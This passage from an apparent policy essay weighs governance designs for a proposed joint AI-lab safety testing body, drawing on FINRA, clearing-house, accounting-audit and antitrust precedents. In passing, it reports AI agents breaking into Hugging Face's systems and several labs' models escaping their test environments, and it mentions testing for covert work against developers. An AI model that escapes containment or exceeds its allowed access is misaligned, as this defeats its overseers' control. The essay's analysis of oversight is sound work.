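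The ten industry seats go to different kinds of firm, and FINRA's members elect only seven of them:

| Industry seats | Who may hold them | How FINRA fills them |
|---|---|---|
| Three small-firm governors | People at firms with 1 to 150 registered staff | Small firms elect them |
| One mid-size-firm governor | People at firms with 151 to 499 registered staff | Mid-size firms elect the governor |
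| Three large-firm governors | People at firms with 500 or more registered staff | Large firms elect them |
| Three others | One each from the New York Stock Exchange floor, independent dealers or insurers, and investment companies | The board appoints them |

FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counted 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones. Each large-firm seat represents 52 firms, and each small-firm seat represents 949. A nominating committee proposes candidates for the elected seats, but others can stand if they collect signatures from 3 per cent of the firms entitled to vote. In 2026 that was five firms for a large-firm seat and 86 for a small-firm seat.

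The board appoints all the public governors from candidates that its nominating committee puts forward. Member firms therefore elect fewer than a third of the governors directly. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. A governor must give up a seat if the other governors decide that he or she no longer qualifies for it, for example after moving from a public post to a brokerage.

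A public governor of FINRA cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or another self-regulatory organisation. Under FINRA's *Article I Definitions*, anyone who was an officer or employee of a broker within the past year counts as an industry governor. A former broker can therefore qualify for a public seat a year after leaving, unless some other business tie remains.

### Two rules for clearing houses

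US and EU law requires clearing houses to have a minimum share of independent directors. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a trade and guarantees payment to both. If a member defaults and its collateral doesn't cover the loss, the other members usually share the rest. Members often own the clearing house, so its owners and users overlap, as SAFA's do.

In the United States, Rule 17ad-25, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, requires most directors of a clearing house to be independent. If the members hold a majority of the voting interests, directly or indirectly, the minimum falls to 34 per cent. The same minimum applies to any committee that can act for the board, so owners cannot move important decisions to a committee they control. The SEC's *Clearing Agency Governance and Conflicts of Interest* (2023) set a deadline of 5 December 2025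 for meeting these requirements, so the rule's effects are hard to judge yet.

The SEC gave two main reasons for requiring independent directors. The interests of owners, managers and members can diverge, and a board is more likely to balance those interests if some directors have no material tie to any of these groups. The SEC also argued that even the appearance of a conflict can reduce confidence in a clearing house, especially when markets are under stress. A National Law Review summary of the proposed rule adds two concerns that apply directly to SAFA. A few large members might use the body to gain an advantage over competitors, and they might limit access to it.

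The minimum is lower for member-owned clearing houses partly because of who bears the losses. If a default leaves a loss of 50 and ten surviving members share it equally, each pays 5, so each has a reason to want strict collateral rules for the others. Investors who own a clearing house earn fees on each trade while its members can still bear much of the loss, so the investors have more reason to accept risky business. The SEC defended the rule against a request to stop counting employees of dominant members as independent. It argued that members' liability gives them an interest in good management, although some may still try to leave the costs to others.

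American securities law also requires clearing houses to represent their members fairly, and the SEC may treat representation as fair if members can buy voting shares in reasonable proportion to their use of the clearing house. A high quota of outsiders would leave fewer seats for members' representatives. Paolo Saguato, a law professor at George Mason University, objected that if a majority of independent directors improves oversight, every clearing house should have one. The SEC replied that its definition of independence also covers ties to owners. A member's employee is less likely to qualify as independent if the member owns part of the clearing house, so a member-owned clearing house has fewer candidates.

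Article 27 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires at least one third of a clearing house's board, and no fewer than two directors, to be independent. This minimum applies whoever owns the clearing house. EU legislators explained in the regulation's preamble that ownership may affect which products a clearing house is willing to clear, and that independent directors should help manage the resulting conflicts.

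The EU requires fewer independent directors but defines independence more strictly. EMIR excludes representatives of members and considers a director's ties over the previous five years. The SEC considers the previous year and lets a member's employee qualify if she has no material tie to the clearing house that could affect her judgement.

| Rule | Minimum share of outsiders | Can a member's employee count as an outsider? | Look-back |
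|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA by-laws | More public than industry governors | No | One year |
| SEC rule, in general | A majority | Yes, without other material ties | One year |
| SEC rule, members hold most votes | 34 per cent | Yes, but an owner's employee is less likely to qualify | One year |
| EMIR | One third, and at least two | No | Five years |

The SEC compared the American and European definitions of an independent director using an example board of six, with two representatives of a controlling shareholder, two risk managers at member firms and two academics. Under the American definition, the risk managers and academics can all be independent, giving the board an independent majority. Under the European definition, only the academics are independent, which is exactly the required third. A board with an independent majority under the American definition can therefore have as few true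 outsiders as one that just meets the European requirement.

The gap between 34 per cent and one third could matter if the founders required approval from two thirds of the board for some decisions. On a board of 15, 34 per cent means six independents, who could together block such a decision, while one third means five, who could not. SWIFT's new supervisory board has only four independents out of 15, which would fall short of both minimums, though neither rule applies to SWIFT because it is not a clearing house.

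Under the SEC's formula, a body owned by the labs would need only 34 per cent of its directors to be independent. A board of two independents and three lab directors would satisfy it, and the labs could still win every vote 3 to 2. The argument about losses does not carry over well to AI testing. A member of a clearing house may have to pay within days when another member fails. If SAFA passed an unsafe model, the labs would face lawsuits, lost trust and perhaps tougher laws, but later and less certainly. The majority that the SEC requires of investor-owned clearing houses therefore seems the better guide for an evaluation body. The lower share fits a compute body better, because its owners bear the losses when it runs badly.

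### Finding outsiders who know the subject

The main practical objection to an independent majority is that outsiders lack expertise. The London Stock Exchange Group told the SEC that requiring a majority of independents under EMIR's strict definition would lead to large, "functionally inefficient" boards. It said EMIR's limited quota of independents left room for directors with expertise in budgets, investment and strategy. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, warned that filling a board with complete outsiders such as academics could leave members under-represented.

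The SEC met this objection largely by allowing members' employees to count as independent. It wanted their technical experience on the board, and it refused to bar employees of the largest members. This approach would suit SAFA poorly. The same definition might let an Anthropic researcher sit as an independent director, unless the board decided that her shares or other ties could affect her judgement. She would know AI well, but she would not reassure anyone worried about the labs judging their own work.

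FINRA relies more on people who have left the industry or once regulated it. Its public governors include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and two former heads of the SEC division that supervises trading. These people understand the brokerage business but no longer work in it. But the securities industry has had many decades to produce retired executives and regulators, while frontier AI is a few years old. Many former employees of frontier AI companies have probably kept shares in their old company or moved to a competitor.

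Hassabis proposed appointing eminent scientists, such as winners of the Turing Award. Their reputations do not depend on any one lab, and a public resignation would embarrass the founders. They could also follow technical disputes that a retired banker could not. Yet many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023, and Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025 and now runs his own AI company. Bengio, the third, does not work for a large lab, but the field has few people of his standing.

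The look-back period can therefore decide who qualifies as independent. A one-year rule like FINRA's would probably admit Hinton, provided he had no remaining business tie to Google, while a five-year rule like EMIR's would exclude him until 2028.

The same difficulty affects less famous experts. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA's working group considered Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. He advises CAISI but had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A strict rule on ties also has drawbacks. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic.

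Not every independent director has to be an AI scientist. The SEC requires a clearing house's nominating committee to show that the board as a whole has a range of skills and experience. An evaluation body could seat two or three scientists beside people from cybersecurity, public health, accident investigation and law. These other directors could judge whether the staff had run a test properly even if they couldn't have designed it. But they would probably follow the scientists on technical questions, so one scientist with a hidden tie to a lab could influence several votes.

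## The case for rivals paying but not owning

Even when independent members hold a majority on the board, the labs are still owners, with a say over reserved matters and perhaps over the budget. In a stricter design, the labs pay for the evaluation body but have no votes or board seats, and a separate foundation or a public regulator appoints the board.

### Gadinis's proposal

Two days after OpenAI confirmed the talks about SAFA, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued for independent standards and audits in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, so a president could dismiss the head of a new AI regulator at will. He has the same objection to the Treasury's idea of an AI version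 of FINRA that reports to a Treasury official.

Gadinis thinks the labs have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. They publish frameworks listing the capabilities that would stop a launch, and they let outsiders test some models before release. But they can't supply independent proof that they follow their own procedures. He therefore proposes a written standard for frontier labs, with outside auditors who check each lab against it.

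Gadinis's precedent is international accounting. Professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write accounting standards, and he calls it a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants gave up control. Members of the new board worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

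This history supports Gadinis's point that an industry may keep paying for a body after losing control of it. But the accountants gave way because they wanted the SEC to recognize their rules in the world's largest capital market. No American agency has similar leverage over SAFA, since a lab can release a model without anyone recognizing its safety standard. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) notes that companies often ignore voluntary self-audits. They could also ignore an independent standard that no law requires.

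### The foundation behind American accounting standards

Gadinis says that the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American public companies, has the same design. A private non-profit, the Financial Accounting Foundation, stands between the board and the companies. The foundation's trustees appoint the board's seven members, oversee its work and look after its funding, but they do not vote on standards. Board members serve full-time and must leave their previous employers.

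The Financial Accounting Foundation used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, so a donor that disliked a new standard could stop giving. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced these contributions with a fee that public companies must pay whether or not they like the standards. The SEC reviews the fee each year.

Payers can still bypass the foundation by lobbying Congress. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have cut reported profits, especially at technology companies. Companies lobbied against the plan, the Senate passed a resolution opposing it, and the FASB asked only for disclosure instead. It did not require the expense until 2004. Frontier labs would have similar reasons to lobby against an expensive test, and they could tell Congress that it would slow American companies down.

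### What replaced the auditors' self-regulation

An independent standard does little good if nobody checks that companies follow it. The FASB had existed for 28 years when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that concealed much of its debt. Audit firms regulated themselves at the time. The large firms reviewed each other's work, and the board that oversaw these reviews depended on money from the profession's own institute. In 2000 the institute's section for firms that audit public companies refused to pay for special reviews of auditors' independence that the SEC had requested, and the board could not afford them without that money.

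Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that registers audit firms, inspects them and can fine or bar them. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, while the audit firms it inspects pay only minor charges. The fee totals $306.0 million for 2026, with $280.3 million from public companies and the rest from brokers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). An audit firm therefore cannot retaliate for a bad inspection report by withholding the fee.

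However, the PCAOB depends heavily on the SEC, which appoints and removes its members and approves its standards and budget. Ho, in *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*, reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins forced out PCAOB chair Erica Williams and then invited candidates for every seat on the board. The SEC later named a new chair and three other new members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such changes are common when a new administration takes office.

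The SEC also approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. The chair's pay fell by 52 per cent, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42 per cent. The PCAOB expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864, according to a board member's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Atkins defended the SEC's control of the budget as a check on the board's power over audit firms and compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He may simply think the board costs too much, since he criticised its salaries during discussion of the 2008 budget (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). The compulsory fee stopped audit firms from cutting the PCAOB's income, but the SEC could still cut it.

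This makes the PCAOB a weaker model for anyone who shares Gadinis's worry about presidential control. A president who controls the SEC also has a large say over the PCAOB. Politicians have less influence over the international board, because regulators can veto its appointments but cannot set its budget or approve its standards.

The PCAOB's job is close to one of SAFA's proposed functions, accrediting auditors. In an AI version, labs would fund the body through a fee, as public companies fund the PCAOB, and the body would supervise the labs' auditors. But Sarbanes-Oxley let companies keep hiring and paying their own auditors, so an AI body on this model would have to police the auditors' conflict of interest without being able to remove it.

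### An experiment with pollution auditors

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain plants had to submit an environmental audit every year and hired the auditors themselves. An auditor that cheated could lose its licence, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable, and many audits cost less than taking the measurements they were supposed to contain.

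The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers kept the old system for about half the plants, chosen at random, and made four changes for the others:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
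3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings. The typical visit came ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 56 per cent were. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would attract no attention. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks.

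With the four changes, the gap between audits and back-checks shrank from about 29 percentage points to 5, and auditors were roughly 80 per cent less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms joining while dishonest ones stayed out. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

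The experiment is good evidence that auditors skew their reports in favor of whoever hires them, and that they stop when that incentive is removed. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each change depends on the others. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked its readings, and one that expected occasional checks might still be lenient to win the next contract.

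The researchers raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether rivals would pay into one. Gujarat's regulator could also punish polluters, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. The plants presumably reduced their pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach an official with that power. SAFA would have no similar penalty, so honest reports might change the labs' behaviour less.

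Back-checks would be harder in AI too. A college could measure the same chimney ten days later, but a second tester of an AI model would need the same version, with the same safeguards and tool access. Even then, two competent teams might disagree about what a test result meant.

### Who pays the people who test AI

Some AI evaluators already refuse money from the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier labs. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and its other sources include the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But labs do give METR access and large amounts of free computing credit, and a lab that stopped doing so could make its work much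 more expensive.

Other evaluators set different limits on their ties to labs. The AI auditing institute AVERI, run by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has taken donations from lab employees, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The interpretability company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a closer tie to a lab. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire now evaluates OpenAI's models.

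With public funding, an evaluator doesn't depend on the labs for money, but politicians gain influence over it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and continued to find vulnerabilities that the labs then listed in their own documents. Neither body can compel a lab to act on its findings.

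The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor as well as who paid. METR's funding rules go further by keeping company money out altogether, but a lab still decides whether to let METR in. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is the proposal closest to Gujarat's design. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary and collect fees from industry. But the fees would be voluntary, and a lab that expected a harsh auditor might not opt in. By contrast, the Illinois law that applies from 2028 makes audits compulsory but leaves the largest developers to commission their own.

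### What access outsiders get

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi reproduces many of the terms, and two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their own terms.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
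|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may interview |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a second, broader assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
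| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms on publication are better than one might expect. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions of its work an essential part of the pilot. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would let readers know that information was missing, though perhaps not what it was.

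Critics thought the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who noted that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had suggested in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment covered less than METR had proposed.

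Staff may also hesitate to talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October, two of whom had helped investigate how its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them said the company told him he had spoken too much to third-party safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It isn't clear from the public record who is right, but the former employees warned that the dismissals had made their colleagues more cautious.

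### The owners' reply

Defenders of ownership can cite all this as evidence that a body without owners cannot insist on access. It has to ask each lab for permission, and it may soften its criticism to be invited back. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said of evaluators who rely on voluntary access that "you have to stay on their good side". On this view, labs would give more access to a body they owned.

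The reply is right that today's evaluators are weak, but ownership has not produced better access so far. The Frontier Model Forum, which its members control, does not inspect their models. METR, which no lab owns, has examined OpenAI's internal records on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, but the Forum has published nothing comparable about a member.

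A compulsory fee by itself secures money but not access. The PCAOB's access comes from the law, which lets it demand audit papers and bar firms that refuse. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though Chinese companies listed in the United States were subject to the same fee. They allowed full inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to end American trading in those companies' shares.

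The Gujarat results suggest that companies need not become less cooperative when they lose control of their auditor, as long as the audit is compulsory. In the first year, 70 per cent of the plants with assigned auditors submitted a report, compared with 74 per cent of the others; in the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Plants that failed to submit risked closure, so the results are weak evidence about labs that can refuse without penalty.

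Without a statute, the labs would have to grant access by contract, and they can do that for a body they do not own. If SAFA's founders agreed to submit their models to it, their agreement would be a contract as well. The labs could sign the same terms with an outside foundation, and make the terms hard to escape:

- Each lab would name in advance the models, records and staff that the testers may see, for several years at a time.
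- An arbitrator, instead of the lab, would decide whether a passage is confidential enough to remove from a report.
- A lab that withdrew would have to give a year's notice, and the body could publish the reasons.

Labs could commit money in the same way. Suppose the body costs $30 million a year and three labs pay $10 million each. Any of them could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget after an unfavourable report. If they paid for five years in advance, the threat would have no force until the money began to run out. An endowment of $750 million that paid out 4 per cent a year would cover the whole budget and remove the threat.

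Technical measures can protect the testers' secrets too. In a pilot that AVERI ran with Google DeepMind, the company could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This safeguard would work no matter who owned the body.

The main difficulty is getting the labs to sign agreements. OpenAI's November agreements are short and narrow, even though the company negotiated them under heavy public pressure and counts them towards its commitments under the White House accord. A lab might accept broader terms from a body whose board it helps to elect, which would give the owners' argument some force. But the testers would lose some of their independence in exchange for access, and the law could require labs to grant access without that loss.

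## The case against any joint body, and what competition law allows

Owner boards, mixed boards and outside foundations are all ways to govern an evaluation body shared by competing labs. Some critics object to sharing one at all. They think each company should answer for its own models, and they expect a shared body to protect its founding labs from competition more than it protects the public.

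### Why rivals might do better apart

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Mark Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely. He argued that customers will want agents they can trust, so a lab that neglects safety will fall behind, and that a lab whose models cause harm will face "significant" liability (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He also pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer without first asking its rivals to do the same (AP, 2026).

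The liability argument is the stronger of the two. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to test carefully, and it can do so without a competitor's vote. Meta's own record supports the argument only in part. Weeks earlier the company had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. That is enough money to influence any company, but the settlement came years after the products reached children. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If an accident does $500 billion of damage and the company responsible is worth $200 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about the other $300 billion.

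Recent events give less support to the argument about customers. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm Fladgate, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had escaped their test environments. In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is a reason for labs to agree on a common pace, or for a government to impose one. It is a weaker reason for a joint testing body, since a lab can invite outside testers on its own, as OpenAI has done.

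Two officials who rarely agree also opposed special treatment for the labs. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argued that existing law already covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Her Republican successor, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Regulation can act as a moat, keeping competitors away from profitable companies, because large companies can bear its costs more easily. An exemption from antitrust law would let them agree on those costs with each other.

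Ferguson was responding to Amodei, who had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let labs hold certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request to Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the whole idea a ruse. OpenAI took a different position from Anthropic, with Altman saying that the labs did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

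SAFA, as news reports described it, would have neither a regulator behind it nor an exemption, so Ferguson's remark does not yet apply to it. It might apply later if a state that requires safety audits accepted only auditors accredited by SAFA. A private standard written by the three founders would then have the force of law.

Existing law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, emphasising monitoring and independent testing, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports. These powers let the government punish a company that breaks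 its promises, but they do not establish before a release whether a model can help to make a pathogen. A public tester such as CAISI could do that without being owned by any lab, but only if it had enough money and access to the models.

The objection most relevant to ownership is that founders will write tests that smaller companies cannot afford. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of it on testing one model, while a developer with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent. A standard can also exclude developers whatever their budget. For example, a lab that runs its model on its own servers could meet a requirement to log users' requests or to withdraw a model after an incident, but a developer of open-weight models could not, because users download and run those models themselves.

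The founders have a commercial motive for strict rules on open-weight models. A Mozilla report in September put these models only about four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. In the same article, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI at King's College London, thought that the labs were sincerely worried about safety and also anxious about sales. Strict rules may still be justified, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, thought the dangers of this outweighed its value to researchers. But when a rule is sensible and also benefits the companies that wrote it, outsiders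 cannot easily tell why they chose it.

### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg also supplied the main alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces it to a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

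The accord's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control at length, and CNA gives the dates that the signatories and the administration set on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including whether they hack into other systems | Announces a process by 31 December 2026; has minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
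| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Forms the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work | Hires one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receives the reports of the internal teams and outside auditors and sees that the company acts on them | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

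This arrangement avoids several dangers of a joint body. No lab can delay a rival's model, and no newcomer faces a test that its competitors designed. Different auditors may also make different mistakes, whereas a weakness in SAFA's tests could leave the same danger undetected at every lab.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*. Two companies could both announce clean audits after passing quite different tests. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The signatories already took some of the promised measures in some form or had committed to them earlier, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

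Khanna (2026), the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, objected that "we do not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other". Aviation is a less clear example than he suggests, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers' employees. But the FAA supervises them and can refuse the certificate, and no agency has that role under the accord.

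Under the accord, competitors will still meet regularly to write standards together, with no constitution, admission rules or way for outsiders to appeal. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data. Both arrangements raise the same legal questions as a joint body.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

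Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without asking what effect they had. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by improving a product or informing buyers.
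3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its losses. Founders who form a company are still subject to section 1, because courts can treat the decisions of a body that competitors control as agreements among those competitors.

At the second step, a joint body has little room to argue that safety matters more than competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price for contracts, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, since the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An evaluation body would do better to argue that it improves competition, because customers cannot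 see for themselves how safe a model is, and reliable test results help them compare products.

Sharing test methods is therefore legally much safer than agreeing on release dates. Suppose two labs share a test that detects whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Each learns how to build a safer product and still decides alone when to sell it. If both instead planned to release a stronger model in March but agreed to wait until June, neither would lose customers to the other. Subscribers would pay the same price for an older model for three more months, which in economic terms is a cut in output. The Mondaq analysis places discussions of model capabilities, training investment and the pace of innovation near the same legal limit.

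In a class action filed in California on 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through their leaders' public replies to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public praise for an essay may not be enough. A joint body would make an agreement easier for future plaintiffs to prove, because its board would hold votes and keep minutes.

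A rule that no member may release a model that fails the test carries an antitrust risk somewhere between that of sharing a test and that of agreeing on a release date. The founders would probably be safer if the body published its results and left each lab to decide what to do, but the body would be weaker. In the last stage of Hassabis's plan, passing becomes a condition of entering the American market. Congress could impose that condition without exposing the labs to a claim that they had agreed on it privately. FINRA has some protection of this sort. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that its predecessor was immune from antitrust claims over restrictions that the SEC had the power to oversee. SAFA would have no supervisor to provide the same protection.

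### Protection short of an exemption

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, relaxes antitrust law for some collaborations by guaranteeing them the rule of reason. Partners who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing owe single rather than triple damages for conduct the notice describes. The Act does not protect agreements to limit the partners' other research, unless the limits are needed to prevent misuse of secrets. Labs could therefore register a project to develop better tests, but not a joint slowdown. A compute body could register as a research venture, or as a production venture if its main facilities were in the United States.

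A 2004 law gives similar protection to standards bodies when they write standards and when they use them to check products. But it applies only to bodies that have open procedures, balance different interests, decide by consensus, and provide due process and an appeal. SAFA would probably not qualify with three founders that all sell closed models and no seats for anyone else. The protection covers only the standards body, so the member companies would still face triple damages for their own part in any illegal agreement.

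The labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. The review covers only plans that have not yet been carried out, so the founders would have to ask before the body opened. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable letter would be valuable to SAFA, but it would not bind a court, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, and the department could later change its position.

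Most antitrust specialists who have commented prefer this route to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of unsigned answers from experts, nearly all opposed a special statute, although a business lobby's panel might have been expected to favour more protection for companies. Several wanted official guidance, and one recalled that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, thought genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise sees more room under existing law than the debate about a waiver implies (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

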